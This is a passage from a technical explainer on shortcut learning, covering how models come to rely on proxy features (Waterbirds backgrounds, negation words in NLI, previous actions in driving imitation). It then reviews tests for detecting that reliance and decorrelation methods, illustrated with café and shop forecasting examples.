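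The recent evidence on chest X-rays is less direct. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that models that scored well on their own dataset did consistently worse on others, whatever their architecture. Shortcuts could explain this, but so could differences in how each dataset's creators labelled the X-rays. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compares which X-rays 18 public models treat as similar. Agreement between models depended more on the source dataset and the angle of the X-ray than on the medical findings. When two radiologists chose which of two X-rays was clinically more similar to a third, no model matched their choices significantly better than chance.

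### Waterbirds and accuracy by group

Hospital records contain many possible proxies. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset to study a single proxy, the background. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on a lake or the sea and 95% of the landbirds are in a forest.

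Bird and background together define four *groups*: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. *Accuracy by group* is the share of correct answers within each. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the data and the model has accuracy $A_g$ on it, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g p_g A_g , \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g A_g .$$

A rule that uses only the background has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The average stays high because the groups in which the proxy is wrong are small. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land, so a model could misclassify them all and lose just 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy.

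Sagawa and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-50 in three ways. In the test set, they split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, which gave them enough pictures to measure accuracy on the rare groups. They then calculated average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
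|---|---|---|---|
| 300 passes through the data | 97.3 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| One pass through the data | 93.8 | 7.1 | 6.7 |

After one pass through the training data, the network behaved much like the rule that looks only at the background. With longer training, it correctly classified every exception in the training set but only 60% of new pictures in the worst group, so it had partly memorised the exceptions. Stopping early and penalising large weights, two standard precautions against overfitting, increased its reliance on the background. Average accuracy varied by only 3.5 points across the three networks, while worst-group accuracy varied by 53 points.

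Researchers have since tested many retraining methods on Waterbirds, but worst-group accuracy is a limited measure. Someone has to know the proxy to define the groups. The score is also an average over the examples in a group, so it can hide failures within that group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of examples, such as the species of bird, inside the smallest groups and found that one existing method's worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7%. The study also used a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. A few wrong labels can matter when groups are as small as 56 pictures.

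### Sentences with "never" in them

Sagawa and colleagues used the same measure for *natural language inference*, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For the MultiNLI dataset, crowd workers wrote the second sentences, and their contradictions often contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Sorting the examples by correct answer and by whether the second sentence contains such a word gives six groups. The language model BERT was right on 82.5% of examples on average, but on only 65.7% in its worst group. The gap suggests that BERT relied on these words, although some groups may simply contain harder sentences.

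Suchin Gururangan and colleagues identified the problem in 2018 by hiding the first sentence of each pair, without which nobody can know whether the second sentence follows. A simple classifier still chose the right answer for about 53% of MultiNLI and 67% of SNLI, an older dataset, when guessing would get about a third right. This test shows that the data contain a proxy, but not that a model given both sentences uses it.

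In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested more directly whether models relied on a different proxy, the words two sentences share. A second sentence that repeats words from the first usually follows from it. The researchers wrote pairs where it doesn't, similar to "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". Models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, usually answered that the second sentence followed.

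### Which of two features will a classifier follow?

These studies each examined one proxy, but experiments in 2026 measured how 37 features of text compete with each other. Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to separate two classes of passages that differed in two features at once. For example, one class was code with Spanish text and the other was English prose. Either feature alone could separate the classes perfectly. When the researchers then tested the model on Spanish prose and code with English text, for which the two features indicate opposite classes, it sorted the passages by language.

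The researchers repeated this for 663 pairs of features and gave each feature a single number, its *feature strength*. Let $D_{AB}$ be the log-odds that the classifier follows feature $A$ instead of $B$, averaged over the two test combinations. The strengths $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the numbers for which

$$D_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B$$

fits best across all pairs, much as chess ratings predict the results of games. A difference of 4 corresponds to a probability of about 98% that the classifier follows $A$. To test the idea, the researchers left out one pair at a time, calculated the strengths from the rest, and predicted which feature would win. The prediction was right for 92.4% of the pairs when they retrained the whole model, a process called fine-tuning. It was right for 96.5% when they trained only a linear probe on the model's internal activity.

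For probes, a short calculation explains much of this. Suppose that switching feature $A$ moves the average internal activity by a vector $a$, and switching $B$ moves it by $b$. The two training classes then lie at $(a+b)/2$ and $-(a+b)/2$ from their midpoint, and a simple probe measures how far a passage lies along the direction $a+b$. A test passage with $A$ from the first class and $B$ from the second lies at $(a-b)/2$. Its score is

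$$(a+b)\cdot\frac{a-b}{2} = \frac{|a|^2-|b|^2}{2} ,$$

which is positive if $a$ is the longer vector. The probe therefore follows whichever feature changes the internal activity more. Both features are perfectly predictive in training, so strength here is a matter of availability, in Hermann and colleagues' sense. For fine-tuning, the size of the change in activity was a much poorer guide, and the two methods ranked the features differently.

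The strongest features included the language of the passage and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits. Lying, flattery and harmful advice were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn another feature shared by the lies in its training data. Describing the intended feature in the prompt usually made a fine-tuned model rely more on it but had little effect on probes. Harmful advice was a stronger feature in a model with 27 billion parameters.

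Training examples on which the features disagree also helped. When the researchers added one of the two missing combinations, labelled according to the weaker feature, the classifier classified the other correctly in 69% of cases. This stopped working when the difference in strength exceeded about 12.7. Holidays that fall on a Wednesday are such examples for the café, but they may not be enough if the weekday is far easier to learn than office occupancy.

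The ranking has exceptions. When two features had similar strengths, about 40% of the fine-tuned models used neither and gave the same answer to nearly every passage. In a few pairs, the feature a model learned depended on how the researchers had combined the two. A model trained to distinguish confident, happy passages from hesitant, sad ones learned mood, but a model trained to distinguish confident, sad passages from hesitant, happy ones learned confidence. Language models wrote the passages and much of the code, which the researchers did not review in detail. The researchers were fairly confident in the overall pattern but expected that at least one of their conclusions was wrong.

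### Copying the previous action

In *imitation learning*, developers train a network to reproduce what a human did in recorded situations. A driving network may take the camera picture and the last few moments of the drive as inputs and predict the driver's next action. The previous action is an excellent proxy for the next one because drivers rarely change what they are doing from one moment to the next.

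Suppose the recording stores ten moments a second and the driver switches between the accelerator and the brake once every ten seconds on average. A rule that repeats the previous action is then right 99% of the time. A network that predicts each action from the view of the road, and is right 97% of the time, makes three times as many errors as that rule on held-out recordings. But if the car starts with the brake on, the rule keeps it on, and the car never moves.

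The fault shows when accuracy is split by whether the driver's action changes. The copying rule is always right in the 99% of moments when the action stays the same and always wrong in the 1% when it changes, which includes every time the driver starts braking for a red light or a pedestrian. The rule is the driving equivalent of the persistence forecast, which also scores well without predicting any change.

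In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine called this problem causal confusion. In their main example, a network trained to imitate a driver can see a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, so it learns to brake when the light is on. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians in the road, so it drives better with less information. They tested this with video games by printing the player's previous action on the screen as a number. Adding the number made networks trained to imitate the player perform worse.

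The same year, Felipe Codevilla and colleagues reported a related failure, which they called the inertia problem, in a driving simulator. In the recordings, a stopped car was nearly always still stopped a moment later. The networks learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so some stopped at a light and had trouble starting again.

The average score on held-out recordings can hide both failures. Accuracy by group can show that a network relies on the previous action, but not how badly it will drive, because the previous action in a recording always comes from a competent human. Once the network drives, the previous action is its own, so the link between the proxy and the right action weakens even if the roads, weather and traffic are unchanged. Developers find out how badly the network drives by letting it drive, preferably in a simulator.

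### What is different about forecasting?

Forecasts can influence their own inputs, though seldom as directly as a driver does. A large fund's trades move the prices that its model uses next, and Google's own changes to its search engine may have spoiled the search data behind Flu Trends. More often, a forecasting model works, like the pneumonia network, until someone uses it under conditions where the proxy indicates something different.

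The developer of an X-ray model can find conditions in which a proxy fails by asking another hospital for its images, but a forecaster can't obtain next year's records. Older records or data from another place, such as a second café on a residential street, may help, but the link between proxy and outcome that breaks in the future might still hold in those data.

Changing an input is also less informative in forecasting. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on two X-rays, the patients' lungs stayed the same, so the right diagnosis did too. Sagawa and colleagues could put a gull in a forest, and it was still a waterbird. If a developer changes the interest rate in a row of economic data, the model's forecast may move a great deal, but nobody knows what the economy would have done at the new rate. The test therefore measures how much the model depends on the interest rate but can't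 show whether that dependence is a mistake.

People can often name the proxy in a picture once they look for it, because they can see the water or the metal token. Proxies are harder to spot in a table of numbers. The café's owner might delete the weekday column but leave the number of bread deliveries, the staff rota and the takings from seven days earlier, all of which follow the week. In a time series, the proxy may be a combination of past values that nobody has a name for, so the owner can't sort the days into groups by it and check the accuracy on each. Proxies in pictures can also be hard to name, since nobody could say what most regions of the NIH X-rays contained that identified the hospital.

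## How can reliance on one feature be detected?

Several tests on past data can show how much a model relies on one feature, but not whether that feature will keep working. Most of these tests take only a few extra training runs, and a developer would usually start with the one that needs the least computation.

The shop example lets us calculate the effect of each test exactly. The proxy is right on 90% of days, and each of the three core features is right on 70%. The best rule for the period follows the proxy unless all three core features disagree with it, and is right on 91.0% of days. A majority vote of the core features is right on 78.4%.

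### Score the feature alone

The developer trains a model on the suspected feature alone and scores it on the same held-out data as the full model. In the shop example, the proxy alone scores 90.0%, 40 points above guessing, while the best rule scores 41 points above. The full model could therefore be getting nearly all its accuracy from the proxy.

A good score from the proxy alone does not prove that the full model uses the proxy. Shah and colleagues' networks, for example, ignored the vehicles in their pictures, although a network trained on the vehicles alone scored well. The developer should therefore also train a model on everything except the suspected feature. In the shop example, this model scores 78.4%, or 28.4 points above guessing. The two gains add up to 68.4 points, far more than the full model's 41, because the proxy and the core features are often right on the same days. Because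 of this overlap, the developer can't tell from the scores which inputs the full model uses.

A low score can mislead too, because some features matter only in combination. Suppose a shop is busy on cold weekdays and warm weekend days, and quiet otherwise. If the data contain equal numbers of cold weekdays, warm weekdays, cold weekend days and warm weekend days, neither temperature nor type of day is predictive alone, but together they determine whether the shop is busy.

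### Remove or shuffle the feature

The developer can remove the feature and retrain the model, or keep the trained model and shuffle the feature's values among the held-out cases. Shuffling keeps the same values in the column but breaks their link to the outcome. Statisticians call the resulting increase in error the feature's *permutation importance*.

Shuffling the shop's proxy measures how much the model relies on it. After shuffling, the proxy is right on half of the days and the best rule scores 65.8%, the same score it would get if the proxy's accuracy fell to 50% in live use. Removing the proxy and retraining measures how well the other inputs can replace it. The retrained model scores 78.4% because it makes better use of the core features.

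Both tests understate the importance of a feature that has a correlated twin. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, work this out for two features. Suppose the features and the outcome all have variance 1, each feature has a correlation of $\tau$ with the outcome, and the features have a correlation of $c$ with each other. The best linear model gives each feature the coefficient $\tau/(1+c)$. Shuffling one feature replaces its value with an unrelated one, which changes the prediction by the coefficient times the difference between two independent values. That difference has variance 2, so the mean squared error rises by

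$$2\left(\frac{\tau}{1+c}\right)^2 .$$

The table applies this to $\tau = 0.6$ and adds the results of the other tests for the same model.

| Increase in mean squared error | Unrelated features ($c = 0$) | Twins ($c = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle one feature | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Shuffle both together | 1.44 | 0.76 |
| Remove one and retrain | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Remove both and retrain | 0.72 | 0.38 |

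For unrelated features, the effects of the two separate shuffles add up to 1.44, the same as the effect of shuffling both together. For twins they add up to 0.40, about half of the joint effect of 0.76. Retraining without one twin hardly changes the error, because the other takes its place. At the café, the weekday and the takings from seven days earlier are twins. If the office workers change their habits, both will become unreliable at once, so the owner should shuffle them together, keeping each day's pair of values intact.

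Shuffling related features together requires knowing which ones are related. *Interpretable Models via Pairwise permutations algorithm* (2021) avoids this requirement by shuffling every possible pair. But a dataset with 300 inputs has 44,850 pairs, and a proxy may have several near-duplicates, so shuffling only two features at a time can leave other copies intact.

Shuffling can also overstate the importance of correlated features. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) showed this with artificial data in which five of the ten features had the same effect on the outcome. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked that pair above the other three, and often above a feature whose true effect was 20% larger. Linear models kept the correct order. The error arises because shuffling creates combinations that hardly ever occur in the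 data, such as pregnant men or full offices on a Sunday, and the score then depends on how the model extrapolates to them.

The two results are compatible because the studies held different quantities fixed. Gregorutti and colleagues fixed each feature's correlation with the outcome, so features correlated with each other had smaller coefficients than uncorrelated ones would. Hooker and Mentch fixed the true coefficients, so any change in the ranking was an error. Even a feature with no effect of its own can have an importance above zero if it correlates with others. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows for linear models that a larger test set does not remove this false positive.

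One remedy is to shuffle a feature only among cases with similar values of the other features. The café's owner would shuffle the office headcount among weekdays and, separately, among weekend days. This avoids impossible days, but it measures only what the headcount adds beyond whether it is a weekday, so it again understates the model's reliance on the information the two features share. Hooker and Mentch also recommend removing the feature and retraining. For random forests, *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) found that shuffling a single column before training gives almost the same accuracy as deleting it. It recommends deletion when several columns must be removed, because a forest with many shuffled columns sometimes has only noise to choose from.

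With some pairs of influences, unlike with twin features, removing either one removes the whole effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to tell from the internal activity of a network that forecasts stock returns whether the market was rising, falling or moving sideways. An earlier version of the paper presented a perfect F1 score of 1.00 as a discovery. (F1 combines the share of a category's cases that a classifier finds with the share of its findings that are right.) But three of the network's inputs overlapped with the variables that defined the market labels, and the network had also been trained to predict those labels.

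With both the overlapping inputs and the second task removed, the score was 0.398. A logistic regression on the raw inputs did slightly better, at 0.435, and the same analysis of an untrained network scored 0.364. Removing either the overlapping inputs or the second task alone also lowered the score to about 0.40 or less, so someone who tested only one of them would have blamed it for the whole fall of 0.6.

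### Measure feature exposure

Removing or shuffling hundreds of features takes time, while feature exposure needs only the predictions and the inputs. Let $\rho_j$ be the rank correlation between the model's predictions and feature $j$, for $J$ features. The maximum and root-mean-square exposures are

$$E_{\max} = \max_j |\rho_j| , \qquad E_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\rho_j^2} .$$

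Suppose a model has 100 features. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with one feature and 0 with the others, the maximum correlation is 0.5 and the root mean square is 0.05. If they have a correlation of 0.05 with every feature, both measures are 0.05. Only the maximum differs between the two cases, so it is better for detecting a single dominant feature.

Both formulas come from *Model Diagnostics*, a post on the forum of Numerai, a hedge fund that runs a tournament for predicting stock returns from anonymised features. The post compares two neural networks with equal training scores, a correlation of 0.0407 with the outcome and a Sharpe ratio of 1.09. Their maximum exposures on the training data were 0.257 and 0.325. The network with the lower training exposure had a higher correlation and Sharpe ratio on the validation data. However, it also had the higher maximum exposure on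 the validation data, so the ranking by exposure reversed between the two datasets.

The post also plots validation Sharpe ratios against maximum exposure for about 80 models supplied by Numerai, mostly neural networks and boosted decision trees. More exposed models generally did worse. This is a forum analysis of one dataset, and the 80 results are not independent, because all the models were tested on the same validation periods. If one popular feature failed in those periods, every model that relied on it would have done worse. More exposed models might have done better if the feature had kept working.

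The author also describes moving a model that had done well in live rounds to their main account, where it lost heavily. The author attributes the loss to the model's reliance on a few features, but some of it may have been regression to the mean, since they chose the model after a good run.

A high exposure does not prove that the model uses the feature. In the shop example, the majority vote ignores the proxy but still has a correlation of 0.45 with it, compared with 0.88 for the best rule. Both the vote and the proxy are usually right, so they usually agree. Any accurate model will have some exposure to any feature that predicts the outcome.

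A low exposure can be equally misleading. A model that relies entirely on the difference between two inputs that have a correlation of 0.9 with each other has an exposure of only about 0.2 to either one. If a model predicts high sales at both very low and very high temperatures, its exposure to temperature may be zero. Positive exposure in one year can also cancel negative exposure in the next, so calculating exposure separately for each period is safer. *Model Diagnostics* notes that when a model's maximum exposure is very low, its predictions often have a low correlation with the outcome. Random predictions, for example, would have almost no exposure to any input.

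### Use cases where the features disagree

A more direct test uses cases in which the proxy and the core feature indicate different outcomes, such as a photo of a waterbird on land. If the model's predictions match the proxy in most of these cases, it relies on the proxy more than on the core feature. Accuracy on these cases is a good measure of that reliance when the core feature determines the outcome, as it does in the waterbird example, because every prediction that matches the proxy is then wrong.

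In forecasting, the proxy may predict better than the core features while its link to the outcome lasts. The shop's proxy disagrees with the majority of the core features on 27% of days. On those days, the best rule follows the proxy 79% of the time and is right 75% of the time, while the majority vote is right only 29% of the time. Reliance on the proxy therefore looks like an advantage when judged by accuracy, so the developer should record which feature the model follows as well as how often the model is right.

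Scoring the model separately on days when the proxy was right and days when it was wrong also helps. The best rule scores 97.3% when the proxy is right and 34.3% when it is wrong, while the majority vote scores 78.4% in both cases. From these scores, the developer can calculate how far the proxy could weaken before the majority vote does better, provided that the core features stay as reliable. With 1,000 held-out days, the proxy is wrong on only about 100, so the 34.3% has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points.

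When the data contain too few disagreements, developers can sometimes create them. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell dogs from cats and added a translucent watermark to some photographs. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In a second, half of each had it, and in a third, none did. The table gives the average AUROC on test photographs of each kind.

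| Training photographs | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermarks on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks that could learn the shortcut scored highest on data like their training data and lowest when the watermark no longer indicated the class. Their scores fell less when the watermark was absent. A test that only removes a proxy can therefore understate the damage when the proxy is still present but misleading.

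In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measure a model's reliance on a suspected proxy without needing the correct answers. They take images that the model does not assign to a certain class, add the proxy, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, and calculate the share of predictions that switch to that class. They treat a share above 85% as reliance and a share below 10% as none. A forecaster can do the same by changing the weekday in the café's records and calculating the share of forecasts that change.

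Li and colleagues' measure of shortcut bias also uses disagreements. They prove that if a core feature exists and a model makes some errors, at least one other feature counts as a shortcut relative to it. A positive score is therefore stronger evidence that a model relies on a proxy if the developer named that proxy beforehand than if it turned up in a search through many candidates.

### Score each period, site or group separately

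An average can hide a failure in one part of the data, so the developer should also score each regime, hospital or branch separately and report the worst result. Doing this revealed such failures on the waterbird pictures. Numerai divides its data into periods called eras, and the charts in *Model Diagnostics* show a score for each. The example model there had a positive average correlation with the outcome on the validation data but lost in two consecutive eras.

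The worst of many monthly scores will look bad even if nothing is wrong. Suppose the shop's proxy stays right on 90% of days for two years. The best rule then has an expected accuracy of 91.0% in every month, but chance alone would lower its accuracy in the worst of the 24 months to about 80%. If the proxy is right on only half the days in some month, the expected accuracy for that month is 65.8%. The developer should compare the worst month's score with the worst score expected from chance alone, and check whether the proxy failed in that month. Accuracy could also fall because the month was hard for any model to predict, so it helps to score the majority vote or another simple model on the same days.

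A model that relies on a proxy can also pass this test if the link between the proxy and the outcome held in every period and at every site. The result also depends on how the data are grouped. Separate scores for weekdays and weekends would not expose the café's calendar model, because it fails on weekday holidays, which are a small part of the weekday group.

### Compare with random choices that have the same exposure

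A model may depend heavily on one feature and still provide useful information beyond it. To measure how much, the developer can compare the model's decisions with random ones that have the same exposure. For yes-or-no forecasts, one way is to shuffle the model's forecasts among days on which the proxy had the same value. The shuffled forecasts agree with the proxy as often as before but contain no other information about the outcome.

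| Rule | Actual accuracy | After shuffling within proxy values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.0 points |
| Best rule for the period | 91.0% | 85.3% | 5.7 points |
| Majority of the core features | 78.4% | 68.2% | 10.2 points |

The proxy-only rule adds nothing beyond the proxy, while the best rule gains from departing from the proxy in the right cases. The majority vote has the largest difference from its shuffled result but the lowest accuracy, so this difference does not measure overall quality. Repeating the shuffle a thousand times shows how large a difference chance alone could produce.

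To test a trading strategy, the developer compares it with random portfolios drawn from the same list of stocks, with the same amount invested and the same market exposure on each date. Wang ran a test of this kind by comparing each trade with random stocks from the same sector. Because the random portfolios come from the same list, they also benefit from any hindsight in the choice of companies. But the test controls only for the exposures the developer thought to match. If the strategy favours small companies and the random portfolios do not, a good year for small companies will look like skill.

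Roy and colleagues tested their explanation of the stock network by switching off the internal features that responded most strongly to the market's state. This greatly changed the network's internal activity. Switching off features they had chosen without the market labels had an equally large effect, while switching off random features, as a control, had a much smaller one. The features that responded to the market's state therefore mattered to the network, but not because of any special role in recognising falling markets.

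### Saliency maps and Shapley values

*Attribution methods* estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. For images, the result is often a *saliency map*, which highlights the most influential pixels. For tables, many developers use *Shapley values*, which divide the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction among the inputs. The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each input's effect across those orders.

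Suppose the café's model forecasts 80 lunches on average and 120 for a particular day. It would forecast 110 for that day given only the weekday, and 100 given only the office headcount. The weekday adds 30 lunches to the forecast if it is included first and 20 if it is included second, so its Shapley value is the average, 25. The headcount adds 20 if first and 10 if second, so its value is 15. The two values sum to 40, the difference between that day's forecast and the average.

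If the weekday has the largest Shapley values on most days, it probably dominates the forecasts, but this doesn't show whether its link to lunch sales will last. Shapley values can also be misleading when two inputs carry the same information, because the two may share the credit. A common way to leave out an input is to fill in values from other days, which can create the same impossible combinations of inputs as shuffling.

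Saliency maps became popular for finding shortcuts partly because they exposed a network that seemed to recognise horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues tested the idea on their dogs and cats with five attribution methods. When the watermark was present, pixels in that area received about twice the average importance, regardless of which training set the network had used. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance. Only 2% to 3% was explained by whether the watermark had indicated the class in training or been evenly divided between the classes. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network at all, produced similar maps.

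The methods could hardly distinguish a network that used the watermark to identify dogs from one that had learned to disregard it, so a highlighted watermark is poor evidence that a network learned a shortcut. The highlighting was not necessarily wrong, because a watermark may still affect the output of a network that doesn't use it to identify dogs. Networks that had never trained on watermarks were less accurate when some of the test photographs had them.

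Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution maps can confirm that a network relies on a visible proxy the developer already suspects, but work poorly for detecting unknown ones. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, with a tag, stripes or a blurred background as the proxy. The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they also tended to highlight it for networks that did not rely on it. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur.

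The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among participants who had not been warned about proxies, the median answer for classifiers that relied on one was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who had been warned, the median fell to 2 only with a method that tests named concepts, such as "tag".

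Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 networks that relied on a proxy and 100 that did not, then trained a classifier to predict from a network's explanations which kind it was. On pictures of simple shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with saliency maps and 80% to 89% with lists of the most influential training examples, compared with 50% for guessing. However, it learned from networks that the researchers had deliberately trained to use the same proxy, so this doesn't solve the problem of finding an unknown one.

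More recent work tries to make attribution depend less on people inspecting single images. Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, point out that networks can recognise a patient's sex from scans in which people see no sign of it, so they compare attributions statistically across a dataset. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) sums the importance of each kind of object over many images, and reports that this detects shortcuts found in only a small share of them. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction to specific regions of training images, which revealed small added patches that conventional methods had missed.

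Newer methods need checking too. *Hide and Seek* (2026) added an artificial shortcut to a growing share of the training images and measured how much importance several methods gave to the real content. This importance should fall as a network relies more on the shortcut. For one version of a concept-based method, it moved strongly in the wrong direction on photographs of faces (a correlation of −0.84).

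Attribution is most useful for suggesting what to test next. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on X-rays after heatmaps had highlighted them. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) automates a similar step by searching for the image regions whose removal makes the network prefer another class. A network that recognises a swan only by its head will fail when the head is hidden, even though the neck and wings are still visible. A person still has to decide whether the region is a proxy or a legitimate part of the object.

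### Which tests need the proxy to be known?

A developer can run some of these tests on each input in turn, without first suspecting a particular input. This works only if the proxy is a single input rather than a combination of several.

| Test | What the developer must know first |
|---|---|
| Score one feature alone | Nothing, if the proxy is a single input |
| Remove or shuffle | Nothing for a single input; which features are twins otherwise |
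| Feature exposure | Nothing, if the proxy is a single input |
| Disagreement cases | Both the proxy and the core feature |
| Separate scores | The dates or sites; the proxy itself if it defines the groups |
| Random choices | Every exposure to match |
| Attribution | Nothing to run it, but often the proxy to recognise it in the result |

Scoring by period is the most useful of these methods for a forecaster who doesn't suspect a particular feature, because the records nearly always contain dates. It can show that something failed, and the developer can then look for an input that failed at the same time.

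Other methods search for groups of cases on which a model does badly. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes several that assume shortcuts are easier to learn than the relevant features and that the data contain some exceptions. One approach trains a small network, which should learn only the easy features, and treats those features as likely shortcuts. For images, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes a method that groups similar saliency maps so a person can inspect a few typical strategies instead of thousands of pictures.

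These methods can mistake a core feature for a proxy. If the easiest feature to learn in the shop's data were a core feature, a simple model would rely on it and be wrong on 30% of days. A search for exceptions would flag those days, even though the feature is valid but imperfect. Bad scores on a group also don't show why the model fails there. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that the failures may come from one misleading cue, several, or a lack of useful evidence in the group's images.

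## Does decorrelating features reduce the reliance?

A common response to a dominant feature is to "decorrelate" the features. Developers use this word for several operations that solve different problems.

| Operation | What becomes uncorrelated | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Decorrelating the inputs | The features with each other | Whitening, principal components, reweighting the examples |
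| Rebalancing | The proxy with the outcome | Collecting, dropping or reweighting examples |
| Neutralization | The predictions with a feature | Subtracting a linear fit, or adding a penalty during training |

A developer can decorrelate the inputs without suspecting any particular feature of being a shortcut, but has to choose which features to act on when using rebalancing or neutralization.

### Making the inputs uncorrelated with each other

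Whitening makes a model learn every direction in the inputs at the same speed, so it helps when the model uses a proxy only because training stopped early. Suppose the office headcount alone determines the café's lunch sales, the weekday has a correlation of 0.9 with the headcount, and both have variance 1. A linear model that starts with both coefficients at zero and takes 20 steps with a learning rate of 0.5 ends up with a coefficient of 0.82 on the headcount and 0.18 on the weekday. With whitened inputs, all coefficients are the same fraction of their final values at every step, so the weekday's coefficient stays at zero, which is its final value.

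Whitening does not help when the proxy carries information of its own. In the shop example, the proxy is right on 90% of days and each of the three core features on 70%. If all inputs and the outcome take the values +1 and −1, least-squares regression gives the proxy a coefficient of 0.66 and each core feature 0.14. The core features' coefficients add up to 0.43, so the model's prediction follows the proxy even when all three core features disagree with it, and the model is right on 90% of days. Whitening the inputs first gives the same predictions, because a linear model can reproduce any weighting of the original inputs from the whitened ones.

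Each whitened input is a blend of the original inputs. If the developer keeps each blend as close as possible to one original input, the proxy's correlation with the outcome falls from 0.80 to 0.71. Each core feature's correlation falls further, from 0.40 to 0.26. The whitened proxy still predicts the outcome because the original proxy did.

*Principal component analysis* also replaces the inputs with uncorrelated combinations, and developers often keep only those with the most variance. Discarding the rest can make reliance on a proxy harder to correct. For the weekday and the headcount, the sum has 95% of the variance and the difference has the other 5%. A developer who drops the difference loses the only information that distinguishes a public holiday from an ordinary Wednesday.

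When two features always agree in the training data, no transformation of the inputs can show which one matters. In the earlier example of gradient starvation, the proxy was always three times the outcome and the core feature always equalled the outcome. Principal component analysis reduces these to a single combination that is mostly proxy. If the classifier reaches a margin of 4 and the proxy then reverses, the margin becomes −3.2, the same as without the analysis. Rescaling both features to the same variance first would give a margin of 0, which is better but still doesn't favor either class.

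There is also a little evidence from networks. One of Yunis's unsuccessful variants used Muon, an optimiser whose effect during training resembles whitening.

### Reweighting the examples

Developers can also decorrelate the inputs by giving some examples more weight in training. Suppose the café has records for 1,000 days. The offices were full on 450 weekdays and empty on 450 weekend days, but they were also empty on 50 weekdays and full on 50 weekend days. Giving each of the 900 ordinary days a weight of 5/9 and each of the 100 exceptions a weight of 5 makes the four combinations equally common. In the weighted data, office occupancy is unrelated to whether the day is a weekday. If occupancy determines whether lunch is busy, a model that uses only the calendar is right half the time on the weighted data.

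The developer can calculate these weights without looking at lunch sales or deciding which feature is the proxy. But each exception now counts as much as nine ordinary days, so a few wrong records among the exceptions can do a lot of damage. A standard measure of the information left in weighted data is the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} ,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of day $i$. Here it is 360, so the estimates are about as noisy as if the café had 360 equally weighted days. Without any exceptions, there would be nothing to give more weight to.

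Reweighting achieves much less in the shop example. It changes how common each combination of inputs is, but not how often sales are high when that combination occurs. The best rule is therefore still to follow the proxy unless all three core features disagree with it. When all 16 combinations have equal weight, least-squares regression gives the proxy a coefficient of 0.66, as before, and each core feature 0.18 instead of 0.14. The three core coefficients now add up to 0.55, which is still less than the proxy's, so the regression's prediction still always follows the proxy.

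The two examples differ in whether the proxy adds information that the core features lack. At the café, the weekday predicts lunch only through its correlation with occupancy, so breaking that correlation makes the weekday useless. At the shop, the proxy tracks something that the core features do not measure. Reweighting is also harder with many inputs. Thirty yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion combinations, so a developer can at best remove the correlations between pairs of inputs.

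### Making the proxy uncorrelated with the outcome

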